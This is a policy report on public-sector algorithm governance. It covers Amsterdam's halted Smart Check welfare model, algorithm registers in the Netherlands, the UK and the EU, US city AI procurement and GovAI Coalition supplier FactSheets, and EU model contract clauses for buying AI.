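Some of the apparent bias in the pilot may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, or about 22% more women. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur roughly one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many of each, chance would be a much less likely explanation. A few months of applications showed that Smart Check did not deliver the promised improvement, but may not have been enough to establish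 whom it treated unfairly.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Members of the team were uncomfortable continuing when the pilot could have real consequences for applicants. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

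### Was the city right to try?

One view is that oversight worked. Amsterdam looked for bias before launch, set out what the model had to achieve, and abandoned it when it fell short, even though the project's managers wanted to continue. Rotterdam had kept its model for years despite weak results. Amsterdam was also open with reporters during the project.

Much of this was possible because the city had its own data scientists, who could choose an explainable method, change the training data and evaluate the caseworkers without asking a supplier for access. Stopping was also easy, because caseworkers could go back to screening applications and the city had no contract for the model to cancel.

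The Participation Council opposed the whole project, although its advice led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In a letter of March 2022, it said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, later said that the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one reason the council had opposed the pilot. Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, a union for people on benefits, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls" and that mistakes would become harder to correct.

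The pilot supported the committee's concern about discrimination, or at least showed that the city could not rule it out. The 3% figure is a weaker argument against the model in particular, because caseworkers already screened every application, and both they and the model were looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. It better supports investigating fewer people, whether caseworkers or the model select them. De Koning doubted that the committee would ever have approved Smart Check, and he was probably right. But if people object to being profiled at all, improving the model's bias score does not address their objection.

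The data scientists also could not decide whether to profile applicants or which groups mattered most, because those were political choices. The city council had little say in them. It learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. She and some colleagues also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied.

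The regional audit office raised a similar concern about the city's algorithms in general. It urged the executive to decide for itself whether they were fair, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that they were free of bias. The executive accepted this advice in the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter written six weeks before Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. It also promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval. For Smart Check, the executive should have had that discussion with the council in 2021, before the city had spent most of the money.

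Stopping the pilot also did nothing about the bias in the existing process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers its own test had found to be biased. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the committee had always thought so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation came out in June 2025. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

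The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent benefit recipients. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of residents giving "valuable input", without mentioning that they had asked the city to stop the project.

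## Public registers of algorithms in Dutch cities and elsewhere

An algorithm register is a public list describing the algorithms a government body uses. An entry like the one Amsterdam published on Smart Check at least lets residents, journalists and councillors know that a system exists and whom to ask about it.

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in September 2020. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) counted eight entries across the two. Helsinki's five were mainly chatbots. Amsterdam's three were a parking control system, a program that sends complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimates how likely it is that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists.

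Cath and Jansen were replying to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the registers for helping people see AI as an ordinary public utility. They considered a register a good first step but warned of "ethics theater", in which a city displays its harmless systems and wins approval for AI in general. The registers left out the systems most likely to hurt people, those used in welfare and policing, and Cath and Jansen doubted that cities would ever add them voluntarily. While they were writing, Amsterdam took two entries off its main page, including one for a camera system that checked whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

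They were right about what was missing in 2021, but they were a little generous in calling the listed uses "largely uncontentious", since the holiday rental model picks out residents as suspects. Their prediction has held up less well, since Amsterdam published an entry on Smart Check and several Dutch cities now describe welfare software in the national register.

### Who has to take part

The Dutch government opened its national register in December 2022 with 109 entries. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), an article on a news site for municipal staff, put the total at 291 in February 2024. Amsterdam had 40 entries, Utrecht 38, The Hague 29 and Rotterdam 11. About 40 other municipalities had between one and five. The Netherlands had 342 municipalities at the time, so roughly seven out of eight had published nothing.

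The register has grown quickly since then. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,421 descriptions in April 2026 and 513 affiliated organisations in June. The organisations include public bodies of every kind, so the total doesn't show how many are municipalities. There are also fewer distinct systems than descriptions, because if five municipalities describe the same supplier's product, the register gains five entries.

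No Dutch law requires a municipality to register its algorithms. In 2024, visitors to the Algorithm Register could still read that a legal duty of transparency was coming. But in a September 2025 letter from the interior ministry, the state secretary responsible told parliament that he did not favour a duty to register for the time being (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). He preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check, with the leaders of each authority answering to their elected council for the result. He also asked the central government's audit service to test how complete and accurate the existing entries were.

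Central government has given itself until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms it uses to select people by risk, according to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a later letter to parliament. Authorities may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. That is understandable, but an outsider could have spotted the literacy problem in Rotterdam's model from its list of inputs.

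Campaigners want more pressure on authorities. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation said in *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) that the promise of a complete register in 2025 could not be kept. A year later Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025), a study of the ten largest municipalities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, argued for compulsory registration.

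Britain makes a similar distinction between central and local government. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, is a form for describing tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a chatbot on a council's website as an example. Central departments and their arm's-length bodies must publish records, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public sector bodies to publish them.

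Few councils seem to have accepted the invitation, though England alone has 317. Sutton was one of ten public bodies that had opted in when Computer Weekly reported on a ministerial visit to the London borough, so at most ten councils were taking part by that route. The whole collection had reached 125 records by spring 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI website.

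The European Union's AI Act requires public authorities, including municipalities, to register their use of a high-risk AI system in an EU database before they start using it. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The database was still unavailable in the first half of 2026, when Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato examined German registers for *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026).

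A municipality can also run consequential software that the Act may not count as AI. Peljto and colleagues relay a concern that the definition could exclude systems that follow fixed rules, even when those systems decide who is eligible for something. A national register that copied the definition would have the same gap. The Dutch register covers algorithms more broadly and already includes such software.

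### One entry, field by field

The Hague uses software to check applications for social assistance. It describes the software in the Algorithm Register's *Application for benefits Assistance /Bbz Maintenance*, which includes these fields:

| Field | What The Hague entered |
|---|---|
| Description | Checks eligibility for benefits from the answers on the application form; the largest Dutch municipalities use it |
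| Last change | 5 July 2024 |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Left blank |
| Status | In use |
| Theme | Social security |
| Begin date | Left blank |
| Contact information | A city email address |
| Goal and impact | To standardise applications and ensure quality |
| Considerations | Concerns residents who apply for social assistance or Bbz, a benefit for self-employed people |

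Suppose the city refuses someone's application. She learns from the register entry that software checked the answers on her form, so she can look for a mistake in the form and ask the city which answer counted against her. The entry has no start date, so if she applied in 2022, she can't tell whether the software was already in use. She would also have to think of looking in the register. The government is waiting for the results of a policy study before deciding whether letters to individuals should mention automated risk selection.

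An ombudsman who receives several similar complaints could ask whether the software caused them all. The description helps by showing that other large cities have the same product, since their ombudsmen may have seen the same fault. The blank under "Impact assessment" is less helpful because it could mean that the city never studied how the software affects people's rights, or that it did and left the field empty.

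A councillor could ask the responsible alderman why a system the city calls impactful has no assessment listed, but getting an answer may take persistence. In an internal evaluation, Gemeente Rotterdam found that staff sometimes had trouble dealing with councillors' questions about algorithms. It attributed this to a lack of awareness, the invisibility of some algorithms and fear within the organisation. Staff were also often unsure what to do when a freedom of information request concerned an algorithm.

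Leiden's entry in the Algorithm Register for a comparable product, Avola, lists the relevant sections of the welfare laws and states that Avola only gives advice, which an employee always checks and may reject. Another municipality's entry for Avola has almost the same wording. The description may be accurate for both, but readers can't tell from shared wording how closely employees in either municipality check the advice.

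### What an entry on Avola left out

Avola is a business rule engine, software that applies rules written by people instead of learning patterns from old cases. Someone first turns the welfare law into questions a computer can answer, such as whether the applicant is an adult, lives in the municipality and has savings below the limit. Avola runs the applicant's data through these rules and gives the caseworker a report with its advice and the data that determined it. Unlike the systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, it has no training files that could be biased. The advice can still be wrong if someone has translated the law badly or the data is out of date.

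In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology studied how much one Dutch city's register entry revealed about Avola, a system built by an outside contractor, Bizzomate. They gave the city a pseudonym. Eight people took part: four municipal employees, two researchers who worked for municipal ombudsmen, and one adviser each from the Open State Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

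The study used system-theoretic process analysis, a method from industrial safety. Engineers developed it for fields such as aviation, where an accident can happen although no single part has broken, because nobody had the information or power to prevent it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone a benefit.
2. Draw a map of who can control what, and what information comes back to them.
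3. Look for unsafe actions, such as a caseworker approving bad advice.
4. Work out the circumstances in which those actions would lead to a loss.

The researchers drew a first map, based mainly on the register entry, and printed it on a large sheet of paper. Six of the eight participants attended three-hour mapping workshops. They spent 40 minutes alone with the map and a sheet of 11 questions, then another 40 minutes comparing and adding to their work. The researchers combined the six maps into one and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

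The campaigners added routes for complaints that the entry did not mention, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked when the city had assessed Avola's risks and whether those assessments still applied to the current version. Municipal staff added political context, explaining that aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and relied on the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system. The ombudsmen's researchers added the least. One thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and both cared more about what happened to the resident than about how the system worked.

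The entry stressed that a caseworker always has the final say. It couldn't show how much time the caseworker has, or whether disagreeing with Avola means writing a justification for quality control staff to check. If a government database contains an applicant's old details, Avola may correctly apply the law to the wrong facts and advise refusal. If the caseworker then trusts the software because it supposedly just implements the law, someone who qualifies for the benefit doesn't get it.

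If someone complains, the complaint goes to their caseworker. The city did not track error rates, so if the same fault affected 40 people, staff might handle 40 separate complaints without noticing the pattern, and nobody would ask Bizzomate to fix the software.

An ombudsman or lawyer who took up the case would soon get stuck too, because the entry said only "yes" to whether the city had carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. The researchers could read the fundamental rights assessment because city staff gave it to them. It mentioned "legal tests" before release without describing them. Its answer to a question about how the city measured errors was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An employee attributed such weak answers to a lack of expertise or resources.

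The failures De Troya and colleagues describe are hypothetical. They found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and Bizzomate may test the software more thoroughly than the city's document suggests. Their study did not include caseworkers, claimants or Avola's developers, though the first scenario depends on how caseworkers behave. Still, the paperwork does have gaps, and these affect aldermen as well as the public. When an assessment gives no error rate, aldermen who rely on it to approve a system don't know how often the system is wrong.

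The city could easily attach its assessments to the entry, with the date and software version they cover, and report how often caseworkers depart from Avola's advice. Reporting error rates would take more work because the city would have to start measuring them. A bare "yes" on assessments is particularly uninformative in the Netherlands, where a government-commissioned evaluation found that the depth of fundamental rights assessments varied widely, according to the July 2026 letter from DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid.

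### What registers ask for

Authorities rarely provide information that a register's form doesn't ask for. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) draws on 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorts the fields into 23 types. It includes national registers and international inventories, but not registers run by a single city. Every register had fields for the system's name and the organisation responsible. Most also had fields for a description, the type of technology and whether the system was in use.

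The fields most useful to someone challenging a decision were rare:

| Information requested | Registers with a field for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Outside evaluation | France, United States |

The Dutch register does better than most, but has no field for appeals or outside evaluation. The US federal inventory covers 21 of the 23 types of information, though on average only 55% of the fields in its records were filled in. Argentina's records were complete, but had only five fields. How much a register discloses depends on both the number of fields and how many of them agencies fill in.

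Das and Guha also checked whether different lists of the same country's systems matched. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European inventory, had 168 Dutch records, but the researchers could match only nine to the 1,507 records in the Dutch national register. They may have missed some matches because the names differed, and the two lists define an AI system differently. But the same method matched 48 of the inventory's 65 Norwegian records to Norway's own list, so naming probably doesn't explain the whole Dutch gap.

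Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a proposed one into a checklist and used it to assess two existing websites. One lists AI in public administration, mainly for other officials, and the other covers research and industry. Both did reasonably well on basic facts such as a system's purpose. The administrative site gave a risk category but no explanation, and its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The other site published nothing on risk. Neither gave the public a way to report a problem with a particular entry.

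The checklist gives equal weight to a missing logo and a missing fundamental rights assessment, so the totals do not mean much. The individual gaps are more informative and match those Das and Guha found elsewhere.

Nine cities helped Eurocities, a network of European cities, develop a more demanding standard, described by Peljto and colleagues. It includes fields for how the city monitors performance, how staff can intervene and how a resident can object. Unlike the Dutch standard, it also separates the data used to train a system from the data the system processes in daily use. These fields are "required", but nobody enforces them because cities use the standard voluntarily.

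### Readers and the work of registration

The ministry behind the Dutch register wants it to serve residents, their advocates, the media and supervisory bodies. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study for the ministry, divided the possible readers into nine groups and included interviews with 50 people. The register had about 400 visitors a week that year, according to a minister's answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. That figure excludes separate registers such as Amsterdam's.

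Rotterdam's Court of Audit examined the city's register in its 2024 report *Kleur bekennen*, a follow-up to the study that had criticised the fraud model. According to de Troya and colleagues, the court concluded that it was unclear whom the register was meant to inform. This makes it hard to write a good entry, because a claimant needs to know how the software affected her and where to object, while an auditor wants error rates and test reports. An entry written for both can easily be too technical for the claimant and too vague for the auditor.

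One solution is to write registers for people who act on residents' behalf, as Utrecht University researcher Nieuwenhuizen recommends in *Algorithm Registers* (2025). She studied five registers and interviewed 20 people: six managers responsible for algorithms, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdog organisations. The overseers and watchdogs found the published information of limited use, and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. But even expert readers want different things, as the Avola workshops showed.

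Nieuwenhuizen also found that registering algorithms is useful even if no outsider reads the entries, because to fill one in, officials have to establish what the system does, which law allows it and how they manage its risks. She calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance at the Dutch consumer and competition regulator, ACM, told NL Digital Government that registration had forced the organisation to decide what it counted as an algorithm and given it a clearer picture of those it used.

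The best argument for registers is probably that they help an authority find out which systems it has, because it can't test or stop a system it doesn't know about. This is also a reason for municipalities to register supplier-built software, whose workings their own staff may never have had to explain. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes largely from people describing their own organisations, and nobody seems to have compared similar authorities with and without a register.

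Rotterdam's experience suggests that the benefit has limits. In Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, Van Asselt of the Court of Audit described the city's internal supervision as weak even with a register in place, and said it was unclear how officials reached their risk ratings. The city had also not yet kept its promise to involve residents in developing algorithms.

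## How US cities buy AI and what suppliers tell them

Officials can only put in a register what they know about a system, and much of what they know about a system they have bought comes from its supplier. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2025) examines how American cities buy AI and what they are able to find out about it. The researchers, largely from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The paper does not name the cities and gives the employees pseudonyms.

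All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, including chatbots, licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that plans routes for snow ploughs. One employee believed their city had never bought anything related to AI, though colleagues said it had. Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves, so they could not retrain a model or change its inputs as Rotterdam and Amsterdam did. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably have less capacity to do this.

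### Six steps and the ways around them

Cities buy AI under the same rules as pencils and school buses. In outline, a full tender has six steps, although some cities leave out the council vote:

| Step | What happens | Who gets a look at the system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A department decides what it needs | The department |
| Request for proposals | The city publishes its requirements and suppliers reply | Procurement specialists |
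| Evaluation | Employees score the proposals and watch demonstrations | The evaluators, often with IT staff |
| Contract | City and supplier agree on price and terms | Lawyers |
| Approval | In some cities, the city council votes | Councillors and the public |
| Use | Employees use the system and deal with the supplier | The department, sometimes with IT staff |

Even when a city runs a full tender, it may not check whether the AI works. Liz, a procurement specialist, showed the researchers how her city had scored an earlier IT purchase. Ten employees gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three suppliers for a live demonstration. A well-organised company can do well on those criteria even if its AI doesn't work. IT staff typically check security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other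 software. They can usually assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended, but a model that learned from data may have learned the wrong thing. When one city bought a chatbot, nobody raised the risk of false answers with the supplier.

Employees can also skip most of the steps, often legitimately. For purchases below a set amount, they can pay with a city purchasing card and go straight from planning to use. Olivia, a director of procurement, explained that cities set these thresholds to concentrate on the riskiest purchases, which they identify by price. But price is a poor guide to the risk of AI. Hugo's city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. Below the threshold, no procurement specialist questions the supplier, no lawyer negotiates and no councillor votes, so the city accepts the supplier's standard terms. In Adrian's city, even the IT department had trouble finding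 out about such purchases beforehand.

A free tool may leave no purchasing record. Adrian recalled an employee who risked giving residents' information to a company by using its free transcription tool, which did not properly obtain consent for collecting data. The City of San Francisco (2025) strongly discourages staff from using consumer AI tools for city business and requires them to get their department's approval first. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* tell employees that the company behind a tool may be able to see and use whatever they type. Both cities depend on staff to follow these rules without supervision.

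Cities receive some AI systems as donations. Palantir, a data analysis company, donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans, so there was no price to trigger competitive bidding. Mari's city, however, puts donations through the same central review as purchases and requires a contract.

A city can also "piggyback" by joining a contract that another government has already negotiated. That government ran the competition and reviewed the terms for its own residents, not the joining city's. The joining city's lawyers and procurement staff often don't reopen the negotiation, so they miss the chance to add terms on AI. Councils in England take a similar risk when they order from a framework.

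Finally, suppliers add AI to software that cities already have under contract. Six of the 19 employees described trouble switching off new AI features, especially in office software the city could not do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but a city can replace a video call service more easily than its email system.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities get most of their AI without a full tender. This is an impression from interviews rather than a count of purchases, but it is plausible because so much AI is cheap or free. Most reformers concentrate on improving tender questions and contract terms. If Johnson and colleagues are right, those improvements will not affect most of the AI that cities use.

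### Reviewing AI separately from the purchase

Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a support ticket, and IT specialists look at what the tool is for and how much harm it could do. They may approve a low-risk tool within a day. For a riskier one, they question the supplier or ask for design changes, and some cities also require rules for staff, public reporting and regular monitoring. This lets a small team spend its time on the riskier tools. However, the scrutiny a tool gets depends heavily on the first risk rating, which reviewers make when they know least about the product.

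San José, in California, has one of the more developed versions. In its AI handbook, the City of San José gives procurement officers three questions for recognising AI:

- Does the technology use data to produce predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions?
- Does it help people make decisions, or make them in people's place?
- Do the supplier's advertisements call the product "personalized", "tailored", "adaptive" or something similar?

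One "yes" may be enough. The question about marketing is crude, but an officer can answer it from a brochure. San José reviews all technology purchases and estimates the risk of each AI proposal. Medium- and high-risk proposals need an impact assessment. The city writes down how staff may use a system, keeps a register of approved systems that affect the public, and continues to monitor the high-risk ones.

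An AI review can cover free tools and gifts, which a tender never would, but only if the reviewers hear about them. Hana's city built its review into its online purchasing system, so she was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Few of the other cities had such a system, and their IT staff often got involved only after a formal tender had begun.

Reviewers also need the power to refuse a purchase. The council in Rebecca's city had adopted a policy requiring the review, and when a supplier told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. Reviewers elsewhere could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. The difference was political, since Rebecca had the backing of a vote by elected members that other reviewers lacked.

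A smaller city may have nobody with technical training to put in charge. Under the City of San Rafael's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), the city clerk, the risk manager and the assistant city managers review medium- and high-risk AI tools and make recommendations to the city manager. These officials probably know the city's services and legal risks well, but they will depend heavily on what the supplier tells them about the model.

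State governments may not be able to fill that gap. Many have created senior AI posts without enough staff, money or authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Some at least offer guidance, such as the Georgia Technology Authority's playbook, which is intended particularly for cities and counties without AI teams (Quinlan, *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*, 2026).

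### The GovAI Coalition and its FactSheet

The employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed often could not get basic facts from suppliers. Companies declined to report accuracy separately for different groups of people, or to say whether their training data included copyrighted material or whether they would train their models on the city's data. They often cited intellectual property, as suppliers do in England.

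San José had the same experience in 2023, when companies hesitated to answer its questions about privacy and data use. Its staff found that other governments shared the problem, and about 50 agencies joined a first meeting that November, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. The idea was that a supplier can easily ignore one city but not hundreds of customers with the same questions. In March 2024 the group published its first templates, including a supplier questionnaire called the FactSheet and a contract addendum. A commentary co-written by one of San José's AI staff, Carnegie Endowment (2024), singled out these two as critical to reforming AI procurement.

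The Coalition has grown quickly, to more than 3,000 members in over 900 government agencies by April 2026, when San José's council voted to turn it into an independent non-profit (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). Agencies can adapt the templates as they like, and Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* reuses the Coalition's questions. Suppliers that join the Coalition's registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for each AI system they intend to sell to governments and to keep it up to date.

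In the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, suppliers answer 23 open-ended questions about their system. They describe its purpose, training data, test data and performance, and explain when it works badly, which biases it shows, whether customers can stay on an old version after an update, and how an agency can report a problem. The coalition compares the FactSheet to the "nutrition facts" on packaged food, which is a little generous because food companies must report the same quantities in the same units, while AI suppliers answer in their own words.

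Several of these combine multiple questions. Under "Training Data", for instance, a supplier must explain how it trained the system, what data it used, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained and licensed all the data legally. One company that sells software for detecting objects in city streets replied that it used its own and commercial datasets, collected "with proprietary methods" and in line with the law. The company addressed the legal question but gave the buyer almost no information about the images.

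### What suppliers wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers independently scored the FactSheet answers using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation. They gave 1 to an answer with little or no relevant information, 2 to a partial answer and 3 to a specific one, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final score.

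Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 receiving a 3. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, 10 a 2 and seven a 3. They did worse still on performance, where none received a 3. Twenty-one reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

One supplier wrote that its office chatbot showed "high accuracy based on internal validation tests" and customer feedback. A buyer can't check this or compare it with anything. Another supplier did better, reporting that its chatbot gave correct and relevant answers 79.5% of the time and that it was aiming for 90%. This answer scored a 2 because the company did not explain how it had tested the chatbot. It could have used 1,000 questions from real users, or it could have written 44 questions itself and found that the chatbot got 35 right. With only 44 questions,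 the true rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 90%, and questions the company wrote might well be easier than real ones.

A usable answer from the supplier of an invented chatbot that answers residents' questions about building permits might contain the following details. The supplier tested the current version in March on 500 questions that residents had sent to three named cities, 400 in English and 100 in Spanish. Two permit officers who did not work for the supplier checked the answers and found serious errors in 6% of them overall, but in under 4% of the English answers and 15% of the Spanish ones. Most of the errors concerned fees that had recently changed. With this information, a city could keep the Spanish version offline for now and link every question about fees to the official price list, which it would not have known to do if the supplier had only advertised "94% accuracy".

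A supplier's answer can be technically detailed and still be hard for a buyer to use. The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, an earlier version of the form, includes a model answer from a fictitious company about software that recognises sounds. The company names its dataset, explains how it divided the data between training and testing, and reports two very different performance figures. The first, an "area under the curve" of 0.968, means that given one clip that contains a particular sound and one that doesn't, the software ranks the right clip higher about 97% of the time. The second, a "mean average precision" of 0.357, is lower because it depends on how many of the clips ranked highest for a sound contain it. Most sounds are rare, so even a good ranking can have many wrong clips near the top. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could think the product excellent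 or poor, depending on which one it was.

Jennifer, a privacy specialist in the 2025 study, said her department asked suppliers for figures such as R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits its data, but did not know whether the results were good. She wanted someone to say what level of accuracy was acceptable. The Coalition leaves that decision to each agency. This makes sense because a city can tolerate more errors from software that finds potholes than from software that identifies suspects, but it doesn't help an office where nobody can interpret the figures.

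The researchers judged only what suppliers wrote, and a good product can have a bad FactSheet. They also volunteered in the Coalition and relied on people involved in it for many of their interviews. That probably makes the findings too favourable to suppliers as a whole, since companies that avoid the Coalition have less reason to disclose anything.

### Why the answers are so thin

Suppliers fear that anything they tell a government will become public. The Coalition publishes many completed FactSheets, and competitors can request other documents under freedom of information laws. "Everything's FOIAed," one supplier told Kuehnert and colleagues. Another did not want to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without legal departments were especially worried.

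Many suppliers also don't know what data their AI was trained on. They build products like permit chatbots on large models from companies such as OpenAI, which don't tell them what the training data was.

These are good reasons for leaving out training data or the details of a method, but much weaker reasons for leaving out performance. A supplier can test its own chatbot on permit questions no matter who trained the underlying model, and publishing the error rate would not show a competitor how to copy it. Suppliers more likely leave out performance because a disappointing figure could reduce sales, while omitting it usually has no consequences. The Coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, and cities buy from suppliers that give vague answers.

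Suppliers also treat the FactSheet as advertising, which is understandable because the Coalition's searchable registry works as a marketplace. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another answered the question on performance by saying that its software cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. Some buyers want this kind of information. A finance specialist in one city did not care how an AI system worked, only how it solved the problem. But a tool can save a lot of time and still put mistakes in the reports, so the city needs to know how often it makes mistakes as well as how much time it saves.

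### The case for the FactSheet as a conversation starter

Kuehnert and colleagues would keep the form, but they argue that agencies should use it to begin a conversation with the supplier rather than to decide whether a product is good. One supplier, asked when its system performs badly, wrote that this would "totally depend on the use case". The city can't assess the system from that answer, but it can follow up by asking about its own intended use. Another supplier said it controlled bias by requiring human review, and a buyer could ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. An agency employee described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it did not expect the city to use them against it.

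Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, advises agencies not to expect suppliers to disclose everything at once. In *New research*, TechBetter's summary of the study, she says they should judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation. Suppliers would then disclose more as the relationship developed.

This is sensible advice for a city whose staff can ask good follow-up questions and can still refuse to buy. It works less well for the small cities that most need the form, because they may not know what to ask. Trust takes time to build, and a city may have signed a contract and lost much of its leverage before the supplier is ready to be frank. Residents, who can read a published FactSheet, will not hear what the supplier says in a meeting. A city that relies on conversations should at least write down what it learns and ask for the performance figures before it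 signs.

### Getting better evidence

The most direct evidence comes from trying the system on the city's own work. San Francisco tells its departments to plan how they will evaluate an AI tool before they start a pilot, so that they cannot choose a flattering measure afterwards. But Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and three employees regretted contract terms whose weaknesses they noticed only after the AI had caused problems. A short trial contract that the city can leave would reduce that risk.

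City employees disagree about who should do the testing. Seven of the 19 employees in the 2025 study thought that suppliers should monitor and audit their own systems. Hana's department had to devise its own measures for its gunshot detector because the supplier neither shared evaluations nor explained how to carry one out. Hugo preferred independent testing because a supplier can choose to report only the flattering results, and because his city's staff would learn from the work. Hugo's argument is stronger, but a city with two IT employees can't do much testing alone. Some cities had turned to university researchers for help with pilots.

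Outside testing would let cities share the cost of evaluating products. Suppliers test on their own private datasets, so they may report 90% accuracy for two products based on very different tests. A shared set of permit questions, with answers checked by permit officers, would let every city compare chatbots on the same basis. The questions would have to stay secret and change regularly, or suppliers could train their products to answer them. Cities would still need local trials because fees and rules differ, but they could start with products that had passed the shared test.

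Many employees wanted certification, so that they would know someone competent had vetted a system before they bought it. They rely on certificates such as SOC 2 for security and company procedures, but have no equivalent for bias or for how a model behaves. The Coalition has discussed a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", with better badges for suppliers that complete better FactSheets. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the Coalition not to base certification on the FactSheets alone. They are right, because such a badge would reward suppliers for describing their tests well even if nobody had checked the results. A useful certificate would have to come from someone who had tested the product, and would have to lapse when the supplier made major changes to the model.

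## Contract clauses for buying AI

A supplier's answers to a questionnaire are more useful to a city if the contract requires the supplier to keep them accurate. A contract can also give the city the right to send in an auditor, for example, or to get its data back when the contract ends. Most councils probably don't employ a lawyer who specialises in AI, so several public bodies have written model clauses for others to copy.

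### From Amsterdam to the EU model clauses

Amsterdam wrote its standard clauses for algorithmic systems before the EU proposed its AI Act. The clauses required suppliers to explain how a system reached its results and to let the city examine it. The EU's model clauses grew out of Amsterdam's. A working group of Living-in.EU, a network of European cities and regions, developed the EU version with the European Commission's internal market department and a group of large public buyers, according to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*. A draft came out in April 2023 and the first full edition that September.

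The latest edition of the EU model clauses dates from 5 March 2025 and was still current in May 2026, according to the European Commission's page *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the update "really minor" because it mostly adjusted references to the final text of the AI Act. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not represent its official position.

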